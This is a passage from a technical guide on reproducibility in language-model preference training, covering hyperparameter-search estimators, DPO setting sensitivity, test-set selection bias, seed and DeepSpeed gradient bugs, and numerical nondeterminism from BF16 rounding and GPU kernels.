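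A stopping rule has to cover the search as well as each run. If a team tunes its own method until it passes the baseline and then stops, it will report wins too often, even though every number in the paper is accurate.

### The expected best score after a given number of trials

Dodge and colleagues proposed using the scores from a finished random search to estimate the best score someone should expect with a smaller search budget. The estimates show how a result depends on search effort.

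Suppose a team has run $N$ trials, and a reader can afford $n$ of them. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is at most $v$. If a single trial has probability $F(v)$ of scoring at most $v$, the probability for the best of $n$ is therefore $F(v)^n$. The team doesn't know $F$, but it can use the share of its own trials that scored at most $v$. With the scores sorted from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(N)}$, the expected best score is

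$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the estimated probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the best of the $n$ draws. One equation in the original paper uses $n$ for both quantities, and *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation with a separate symbol for each.

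Take two methods with four trials each. Method A's trials score 50, 52, 54 and 60, and method B's score 55, 55, 56 and 56. With one trial, the expected score is the mean, 54.0 for A and 55.5 for B. With four draws, A's expected best score is

$$\frac{1\times50+15\times52+65\times54+175\times60}{256}\approx58.0$$

B's best score is 55 only if all four draws are 55, which has a probability of $1/16$, so its expected best is about 55.9. A is therefore the better choice for someone who can run four trials, but B is better for someone who will train only once. If a paper reported only the best runs, 60 and 56, readers could not see that B is better for a single run.

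The same reversal occurs in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, but the network overtook it with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, would take 55 random trials, or 18 GPU-days. The BiDAF paper had not described any hyperparameter search.

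The formula assumes that trials are independent draws from the same distribution, as in random search. Adaptive and manual searches violate this assumption because later trials depend on earlier ones. For a complete grid, the formula gives the exact expected result of drawing settings from that grid at random, with repeats allowed, as long as each setting keeps its recorded score.

The result also depends on the search ranges, since adding useless learning rates lowers the whole curve. Failed runs belong in the calculation too. If method A's team discarded the run that scored 50 as a failure, A's expected score with one trial would rise from 54.0 to 55.3, and B's lead would almost disappear. The formula cannot predict the expected score for more than $N$ trials. If trials of one method take longer, the budget should be measured in GPU-hours instead of trials.

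### Criticism of the estimator

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is too low on average whenever $n$ is above 1 and scores vary. It draws from the observed scores with replacement, so four draws from A's trials have a $(3/4)^4$, or 32 per cent, chance of missing the 60. They proposed an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different trials. In one simulation with 25 trials, the original estimator's average was higher for the worse of two text classifiers at budgets of 20 to 25.

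In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) agreed that the original estimator is biased but replied that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations, the original had the lowest mean squared error. When they drew 15 to 30 trials from real searches, it also picked the worse of two models less often than the unbiased version did.

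The number of trials matters more than the choice between these estimators. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same searches. With both estimators, the two samples led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. Resampling the trials to get error bars doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues found that, for a budget of 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 70 per cent of the time.

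A tuning curve plots the best score found against the number of hyperparameter settings tried. Lourie and colleagues derived confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once. They recommend plotting the median best score because the mean can depend heavily on rare results.

| Trials | Original mean, A / B | Unbiased mean, A / B | Median, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 / 55.5 | 54.0 / 55.5 | 52 / 55 |
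| 2 | 56.0 / 55.8 | 56.7 / 55.8 | 54 / 56 |
| 3 | 57.2 / 55.9 | 58.5 / 56.0 | 60 / 56 |
| 4 | 58.0 / 55.9 | 60.0 / 56.0 | 60 / 56 |

With two trials, A leads on both means but B leads on the median. A's advantage comes entirely from one score of 60. One such score in four trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true frequency anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. Four trials are enough to illustrate the formula but far too few to justify recommending a method. Lourie and colleagues used 48 trials per model in their worked comparison, which is more than most alignment teams run for a baseline.

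### A map of DPO's settings

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most detailed public record of a DPO search. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci dataset. Every size was trained with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and beta (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus others for a total of 10 to 18 per size. They also ran the nine shared combinations on three Llama models, and scored models on four chat benchmarks and seven fixed tests. At 4 billion parameters, the 16 settings spanned 295 Elo points, more than DPO's total gain of 176 over the SFT checkpoint.

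Mahadik and colleagues score a selection rule by its regret, which runs from 0 if the rule picks the best setting in the grid to 1 if it picks the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests. At 0.6 billion parameters, this rule picked the worst setting for chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and good scores was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for the fixed tests.

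Part of the problem is that the loss itself changes with beta. But even when they held beta fixed and compared only learning rates, the correlation between loss and overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model size. This can also affect an adaptive search. In an earlier set of runs, they gave an optimiser 20 trials per model size to minimise the held-out loss. At 4 billion parameters, the trial with the lowest loss ranked first of 19 on the fixed tests and sixteenth on chat.

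Loss is also a poor guide to which checkpoint of an SFT run to keep. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 60 runs on mathematics. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave an accuracy 0.70 points lower than keeping the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers was 0.71 points better than choosing by loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35). Keeping the last checkpoint is thus a reasonable rule in small SFT experiments and takes one sentence to report.

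### Settings that did not transfer

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table shows the best learning rate and beta for each dataset over all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using the best Dolci settings on UltraFeedback.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
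| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on Dolci was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues attribute this reversal to the preference data, but the runs also differed in their length limits and number of updates. At the same batch size, one epoch took 2,031 updates on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. A run with fewer updates often needs a higher learning rate, and all the best settings on UltraFeedback used the highest rate in the grid. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of the preference pairs caused the reversal, but it is still a good reason to retune on a new dataset, which usually changes the number of updates too.

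Settings also transferred unpredictably between model sizes. On chat, the rankings of the nine settings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but tended to reverse between these two groups. Across all benchmarks, the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion and 0.287 at 8 billion. A smooth effect of model size would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so chance may have contributed.

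A short run on the target model was more informative. After 600 updates, about 30 per cent of training, the rank correlation with the final order was 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the leader at that point also finished first. The early ranking isn't always reliable. In the 1.7-billion-parameter UltraFeedback runs, the correlation for chat was only 0.08 after a fifth of training and rose to 0.72 at about 30 per cent.

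These early scores come from checkpoints of full-length runs, so copying the approach means starting each run with the full-length learning-rate schedule and pausing it at 30 per cent. The settings might rank differently in complete runs on 30 per cent of the data.

Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed. If the seed alone shifted ratings with a standard deviation of 20 Elo points, sixteen equally good settings would still span about 70 points. Most of the 295-point gap would remain, but the order of the top few settings could easily change. The winners also often lie at the edge of the grid. Every Dolci winner in the table has the lowest beta tested, and every UltraFeedback winner at 1.7 billion parameters or more has the highest beta and learning rate of the shared grid. The study therefore shows which of the tested values worked better, but not which values are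 best.

### Comparing methods across a grid

Mahadik and colleagues studied only DPO. The main evidence on how losses compare across many settings is *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, in which Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO in 2024. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another, with a separate reward model as the judge. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, seven times the total for the 2026 study, though on older GPUs.

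DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO scored about the same at their best settings, where DPO won 47.5 per cent of direct comparisons with SimPO. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile, which beat three quarters of that method's other runs, and DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3 per cent. They describe this decline as sharp, which seems strong for a change of about three percentage points, but SimPO and length-normalised DPO also had higher average scores than DPO across their hyperparameter grids.

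The 75th percentile is a useful point of comparison for people with small budgets because it is roughly the best score they could expect from two or three random trials. Few users will ever match the best score from a large grid. The probability that all $n$ random trials score below the 75th percentile is $0.75^n$, so the median best score reaches it when $0.75^n=0.5$, or $n\approx2.4$.

Percentiles also avoid a problem with comparing best runs, which is that a method with more runs has more chances at a high score. Ahrabian and colleagues tried five betas for DPO but 24 combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO, each with the same learning rates and numbers of epochs. SimPO's best run was therefore chosen from almost five times as many runs as DPO's.

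But percentiles depend on how wide the search ranges are. DPO's betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range will usually include more poor values, which makes a method look more sensitive. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened the ranges until results levelled off or became very erratic, but SimPO did better on average at lower betas, and they tested none below 1.0.

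The 2026 results support the part about DPO. Mahadik and colleagues also found large differences between settings and good results at low betas, with other models and data. Their results don't show whether SimPO is less sensitive to its settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO's beta and gamma as difficult to set and proposes a loss with a single coefficient, which can be computed from the data. Researchers proposing a replacement have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but their description is compatible with SimPO's robustness in the 2024 study. SimPO's results may vary little within a range that suits the model and data, and still be very poor outside it, as they were in the SamPO experiments with a beta of 0.1. The 2024 findings are a reason to try SimPO first, with a small search, but not to skip tuning.

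### Choosing settings on the test benchmark

Suppose a team tries 16 settings, scores them all on AlpacaEval 2 and reports the highest score. If each answer either wins or loses and the true win rate is 50 per cent, the measured win rate on 805 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the 16 models were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would on average be 3.1 points too high. The excess is smaller in practice because all the models answer the same questions, but it can still be as large as the margin between two methods.

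A test set used to choose between models has served as a validation set, whatever it is called. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that each model's score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate, but the selected model's score is not, because selection favours models that scored well partly by luck.

How much this harms a comparison depends on how many trials each method had. If both methods had 16 similar trials, both scores are too high by about the same amount, and the difference between them may be nearly right. If the baseline had a single run, only the new method's score is too high. Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT checkpoint by its score on the test set. Every method started from that checkpoint, so the choice probably had little effect on the ranking, though it may have raised all the scores slightly.

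The remedy is to choose on one set of questions, fix the choice, and score it on others, as Chang and colleagues did in their main comparisons. The validation set doesn't need to be huge. When they chose by generated answers, increasing it from 32 to about 310 mathematics questions raised accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points. For commonsense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 raised accuracy by 0.87 points.

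A team with no questions to hold out could choose settings on one chat benchmark and report results on another. In the Qwen3 grids of Mahadik and colleagues, the average correlation between rankings from different chat benchmarks was between 0.47 and 0.84. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, AlpacaEval's rankings correlated negatively with those from the other three benchmarks (−0.42 to −0.17). Rankings from the fixed tests agreed so little that a setting chosen on one test may do poorly on another.

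### What a group with few GPUs can do

Mahadik and colleagues used 169 H100 GPU-hours for their nine UltraFeedback runs at 8 billion parameters, or about 19 per run. The earlier operation count gave 2.7 GPU-hours for one epoch over 60,000 similar pairs, at an average of 500 tokens per sequence. Micro-batches of one pair and sharding overhead may explain much of the difference. The 14-billion-parameter runs took 165 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 8-billion ones, so model size alone is a poor predictor of GPU-hours. Timing one run is a safer way to estimate how many will fit the group's compute budget.

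At 19 GPU-hours per run and $3 per hour, six trials for each of two methods would cost about $680. The group could instead pause each method's six trials at 30 per cent of training and finish only the best two. This takes 3.2 full runs' worth of compute per method and lowers the cost to about $365. That figure excludes evaluation, which made up 29 per cent of the GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues report.

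A group that stops some runs early can't use the expected-best formula, which requires a final score for every trial. It can instead publish the early scores and its rule for dropping runs.

Random search is a sensible default at this scale. Mahadik and colleagues used their data to simulate five search methods. With compute for about two full runs, no adaptive method did detectably better than random search. With compute for about 16, several did better, although this result depended on how the simulation filled the gaps between measured settings. A small group therefore loses little by searching at random, and it can use the formula if it finishes its trials.

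If the budget doesn't allow a thorough search for both methods, the baseline should get the larger share. Dodge and colleagues point out that when a method with a small search beats one with a large search, more tuning of the winner would not overturn the result. If the method with the larger search wins, the extra trials may be the reason. A new loss that beats the baseline with four trials against eight is more convincing than one that wins with eight against four, if the margin exceeds the noise in the scores.

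*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is a good example of reporting on this scale. It discloses that the main comparisons use a single seed and that the confidence intervals don't account for the selection of settings. It also reports results for all twelve combinations of two variants, three learning rates and two training lengths, using them to check sensitivity rather than to choose the best setting. Readers can see how much the result depends on the learning rate, though the experiment is too small to settle which loss is better.

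Groups can also run fewer trials by using published searches to set their search ranges. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores and training costs of their checkpoints, but not the checkpoints themselves. A group can use these records to decide which learning rates to try on a Qwen3 model, but it still has to train its own DPO baseline from the SFT checkpoint that its new method uses.

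## Random seeds, software faults and numerical differences

Someone who copies every published setting may still get a different score. The discrepancy has four possible causes, and a separate check isolates each one.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A different seed | Retrain with several seeds on the same machine and software |
| A software fault | Retrain in another library, or with the suspect feature switched off |
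| Rounding in training | Retrain with the same seed on another GPU model or number of GPUs |
| Rounding in evaluation | Score the same saved checkpoint again on another GPU or with another batch size |

The last check, evaluating the same checkpoint again, takes the least compute because it needs no training, so it makes sense to run it first. If the score changes by two points, a two-point difference between two trained models is weak evidence about their training.

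### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. BF16, a 16-bit format that most language models use, has no value between 1 and 1.0078, so any result in that gap goes to the nearer end. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

$$(0.0016+0.0027)+1\approx1.0043\;\rightarrow\;1.0078$$

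$$(0.0016+1)+0.0027\;\rightarrow\;1+0.0027\;\rightarrow\;1$$

In the first order, the two small numbers together bring the sum past 1.0039, the midpoint of the gap, so the result rounds up. In the second, each small number is added separately and lost to rounding. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result because the gap above 1 is only about 0.0000001. FP32 still rounds, though, so adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders changes the last digits.

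Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into parts, adds up each part and combines the results. The split can depend on the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the batch size, so the same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

### A seed that never reached the data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists two main ways a seed affects fine-tuning: the order of the training batches and the starting values of new parameters, such as LoRA adapters. Full fine-tuning adds no new parameters, so without dropout the seed affects only the order of the data.

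In Li's comparison of eight algorithms, the project's software, OXRL, never passed the seed to PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which shuffles the data and divides it among GPUs. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0. Runs labelled with seeds 42, 123 and 456 therefore trained on the same examples in the same order, and at 1.5 billion parameters all three DPO runs scored exactly 51.18 per cent on GSM8K.

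Li discovered the fault after the main experiments, repaired it and retrained five methods at that size.

| Method | Score before repair | Three seeds after repair | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
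| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

The methods stayed in the same order, but the old scores for DPO and SimPO were each higher than all three of that method's new scores. SimPO's old score, 43.44, was 4.8 points above its new mean. An old score could be the highest by luck, since each of four equivalent runs has a one in four chance of scoring highest. Before the repair, however, SimPO's score had a standard deviation of zero, which made it look very precise.

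A standard deviation of zero across seeds is a warning sign because different models rarely get the same score. GSM8K has 1,319 questions. If changing the seed moves scores with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or about nine questions, two runs will tie about 3 per cent of the time and three runs about 0.1 per cent. A tie does not prove that two models are identical, though, since SFT and DPO both scored 33.97 at 0.5 billion parameters despite training with different losses.

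A more direct test, which takes a few minutes, is to print the identifiers of the examples in the first few batches under two seeds and check that they differ. After a few updates, the losses and a checksum of the weights should differ too. Running one of the seeds twice then shows whether the results repeat exactly on that machine or whether rounding adds further variation.

Some of OXRL's other results still look doubtful by this standard. At 3 billion parameters, the repaired runs of DPO and SimPO with seed 42 scored 16.45 and 6.90, the same as before the repair. A new data order would be unlikely to reproduce both scores, so these may be the old runs, or the repair may not have worked in them. Li's standard deviation of 2.01 points for DPO at this size comes from only two runs, one of which is the seed-42 run.

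Li trained LoRA adapters at the 7-billion-parameter scale with two seeds and reported a standard deviation of zero for SFT, DPO and SimPO. LoRA normally starts from random values, so two working seeds should have given different results even with the data in a fixed order. Li did not repeat these runs after the repair, so readers should treat each score as the result of a single run.

Li also tested 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each. For 12 variants, the final losses were byte-identical across seeds, but accuracy differed between seeds for all 20. If the weights of those 12 were also identical across seeds, their differences in accuracy must have come from evaluation and do not measure how much training varies.

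### Gradients that never reached the optimiser

A software fault can lower the score of every run, whatever the seed. Limozin and colleagues found one in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs that TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory can use. It affected runs with *CPU offloading*, which keeps the optimiser's data in ordinary computer memory and updates the weights on the CPU.

Offloading saves GPU memory but slows training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it can move the 32-bit weights and AdamW's two averages, 96 GB in total, off the GPUs. According to PyTorch's *zenflow stall free offloading engine for llm training*, the CPU's part of a step can take more than 4 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100s, while the backward pass takes about 2 seconds. The GPUs are then idle for over 60 per cent of the time.

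During gradient accumulation, DeepSpeed copied only the gradients of the first micro-batch to the CPU. It computed the rest on the GPU but never passed them to the optimiser.

Suppose a team trains with an effective batch size of 64 on eight GPUs, using micro-batches of one example and eight accumulation steps. With the fault, each update uses 8 examples instead of 64. Over three epochs of 46,000 examples, the optimiser receives gradients from about 17,000 examples instead of 138,000, although the GPUs process all of them. AdamW partly masks the fault because it rescales its steps, which keeps the updates roughly the usual size. The main sign in the training log is an unusually low gradient norm.

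DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the fault in September 2024 while repairing an accumulation error. Limozin and colleagues corrected the fault in 2026. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* mentions that a comment on the 2024 change had already pointed out the problem.

Limozin and colleagues tested this repair in the same set of SFT runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they used to measure the effect of loss averaging. The training data were 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The averages cover six tests, three of which appear in the table, and the standard deviations are over three seeds.

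| Software | AIME'24 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser repaired | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, which does not use DeepSpeed | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The repaired version agrees with verl, which is strong evidence that the faults caused the gap. The faulty version scored 5.7 points too low on average, but its standard deviation across seeds was only 0.8. Running more seeds would have made the average more precise without correcting this error.

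### Which published comparisons the fault touched

The fault matters for a group of papers that mix SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage and report better results than the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Their new methods ran in verl, so the fault could lower only the scores of the SFT baselines.

| Method | Origin of its SFT baseline |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | OpenRLHF with an offloaded optimiser, so both faults applied |
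| Prefix-RFT | Taken from LUFFY |
| ReLIFT | LLaMA-Factory; the team has not released its configuration, so the optimiser fault is likely but not certain |
| HPT | Not described in detail |
| SRFT | Weak because of its hyperparameters, a separate problem |

On six mathematics tests, a correctly trained SFT model scored 52.2, which is higher than the published scores of LUFFY (50.1) and Prefix-RFT (51.8) and close to those of HPT (52.7) and SRFT (53.2). Adding 500 steps of GRPO after SFT raised the score to 57.0. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by GRPO scored 43.7 on the tests that all the papers reported, while the best mixed method scored 21.5.

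Extra compute could explain part of the lead at 57.0. By Limozin and colleagues' formula, SFT plus 500 GRPO steps takes about 1.4e20 operations, roughly twice LUFFY's 6.65e19. They also ran a short version with 50 GRPO steps and a higher learning rate, which took 3.63e19 operations and scored 55.6. This version still beat the mixed methods on mathematics, with less compute than LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored 62.5 and the full sequence scored 59.9. Limozin and colleagues did not test whether a mixed method would help after a correct SFT stage, but they say it might.

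Faults were identified in DeepSpeed 0.18.9 and OpenRLHF 0.9.10. DeepSpeed has had related faults since. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes one in which offloading kept only the last of several gradients. In another, which DeepSpeed traces to versions 0.18.6 through 0.18.10, training depended on the batch size per GPU even when the effective batch size was the same.

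The offloading fault that Limozin and colleagues found affects only runs that combine an offloaded optimiser, gradient accumulation and the first or second of DeepSpeed's three levels of sharding. Readers can tell whether the fault could have affected a result only if the paper states these three settings and the library version. A team can check its own setup by computing the gradient norm of one batch with offloading on and again with it off. The two values should differ only by rounding error.

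### Rounding in training

Rounding differences can grow during training because each update changes the weights used to compute the next gradients. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which repeatedly training an image network under identical settings produced substantially different weights.

Most of the original OXRL runs, which each used one GPU, gave identical scores across seeds. One exception was IPO at 0.5 billion parameters, which scored 34.19 with one seed and 34.65 with the other two, a difference of six questions. All three runs should have had the same data order, so rounding in training or evaluation may be responsible, though Li does not identify the cause.

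A run may not repeat exactly, even on one GPU, if a kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU) adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such a matrix multiplication 50 times on the same input. They tested six matrix shapes on three GPU models, and in 15 of the 18 cases all 50 results differed. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order in which the software adds gradients.

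None of these experiments measured how much rounding alone changes the score of a preference-trained model. A team could find out by training with the same seed on two types of GPU and evaluating both checkpoints on one machine.

Rounding can also distort training in a consistent direction. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than about 0.000001 per update, so a weight of 0.01 stored only in BF16 would round back to its old value every time. The usual setup avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, but readers can't tell from "trained in BF16" whether a team kept one.

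### Rounding in evaluation

Yuan and colleagues evaluated four published models and did no training themselves. They tested each model under twelve configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Many researchers expect this to give the same answer every time.

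The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
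| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" comes from the 9.15, which is a standard deviation, so the best and worst configurations were further apart than that. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If every configuration produced 30 new answers, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being right, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, and any other probability would make it smaller. The result for the Qwen-based reasoning model is therefore about as large as generating new, independent answers can produce, and chance variation across the twelve configurations may have raised it. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point.

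The variation starts with a near tie between two tokens. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Under another configuration, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know". Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before answering, so near ties have more chances to occur. Under BF16, the lengths of their answers to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens.

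Fu and colleagues found similar variation on a single GPU when they changed only the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation was about as large in all four models they tested, so a model's benchmark score probably varies more if its answers are long or it is often uncertain.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either using FP32 for a single greedy run or sampling several answers per question and reporting the average with error bars. Under BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model's average accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 sampled answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 answers, the standard deviation under FP32 was 0.7 points, so precision no longer made a clear difference.

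These figures show that a five-point lead on AIME'24 from one greedy run per model is weak evidence that one training method is better. They do not show that training is hard to reproduce, because the weights were the same in every configuration. In online training, however, rounding differences during generation can also affect training, because a different token can lead to a different response, reward and update.

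Differences between GPUs can come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so when an evaluation by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on different GPUs. The share of problems with diverging answers changed by as much as 37.6 per cent. They fixed the date for their reported experiments.

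### Kernels that fix the order of addition

Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation of why hosted models give varying answers even when users turn sampling off. The server groups requests from many users, so the batch size changes with the load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes how kernels split their sums.

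*Batch-invariant kernels* add the numbers for each request in the same order, regardless of batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025) summarises a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with ordinary kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, now offer modes based on this idea.

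These modes do not remove every difference. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, the way the software divides long prompts and the reuse of earlier computation, and found mismatched outputs in both vLLM's and SGLang's modes. Teams that rely on such a mode should therefore test it under their own settings.

Estimates of the cost vary widely because they measure different things:

- Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent for the matrix multiplications in Thinking Machines Lab's kernels.
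- *LLM-42* (2026) ran eleven requests together and found that throughput fell by 56 per cent if just one of them needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8 per cent more latency for its own system.
- *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each computation by padding instead of making every kernel batch-invariant, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

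Running at half the usual speed may be acceptable for a benchmark of a few hundred questions, but it would add many GPU-hours to online training, where the model generates text throughout the run.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different GPU models. In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues presented ReproFuse, which makes the output of a model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications) bit-for-bit identical on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. It chooses the order of every sum based only on the shape of the matrices. It also avoids tensor cores, the GPU's fast matrix units, because their rounding differs between generations.

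They compared it with LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method, which stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. They tested three models on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding.

| Method | Problems with different answers on at least two GPU models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31 to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0 to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0 to 0.08% |

With ReproFuse, the only remaining difference was a single token in one problem. It came from the attention calculation, which ReproFuse does not control, and it did not change the final answer.

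Cooper and colleagues also explain why higher precision alone cannot guarantee identical text. About 1 per cent of tokens were close to a tie, with the top two log-probabilities within 0.1 of each other, and this share fell roughly in proportion as they narrowed the range. Reducing the rounding error tenfold therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer but does not eliminate them.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is itself slow, since FP32 takes about twice as long as BF16 according to Yuan and colleagues. Compared with TF32, a less exact tensor-core format, avoiding tensor cores made matrix multiplication 2.4 times slower during text generation and 5.6 times slower during prompt processing. The benefit of ReproFuse is repeatability, since its accuracy was practically the same as LayerCast's.

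### What repeated seeds estimate

Training with several seeds estimates how much the score varies when the data order and any random starting values change but everything else stays the same. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of $n$ runs and $\bar{s}$ is their mean, the standard deviation is

$$SD=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

The standard deviation (SD) describes how far individual runs typically fall from the mean. The standard error, $SD/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs, describes the uncertainty of the mean. A paper that reports "49.1 ± 0.6" has to specify whether 0.6 is the standard deviation or the standard error.

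DPO's three repaired scores in OXRL have a standard deviation of 0.75. Li divided by $n$ instead of $n-1$ and got 0.61, which understates the variation when there are so few runs. The standard error is 0.43, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from 47.2 to 50.9. KTO's standard deviation is 2.17, and its interval runs from 45.8 to 56.5. Three seeds can be enough to show that a method is unstable, but are too few to measure a one-point difference between two methods that vary this much.

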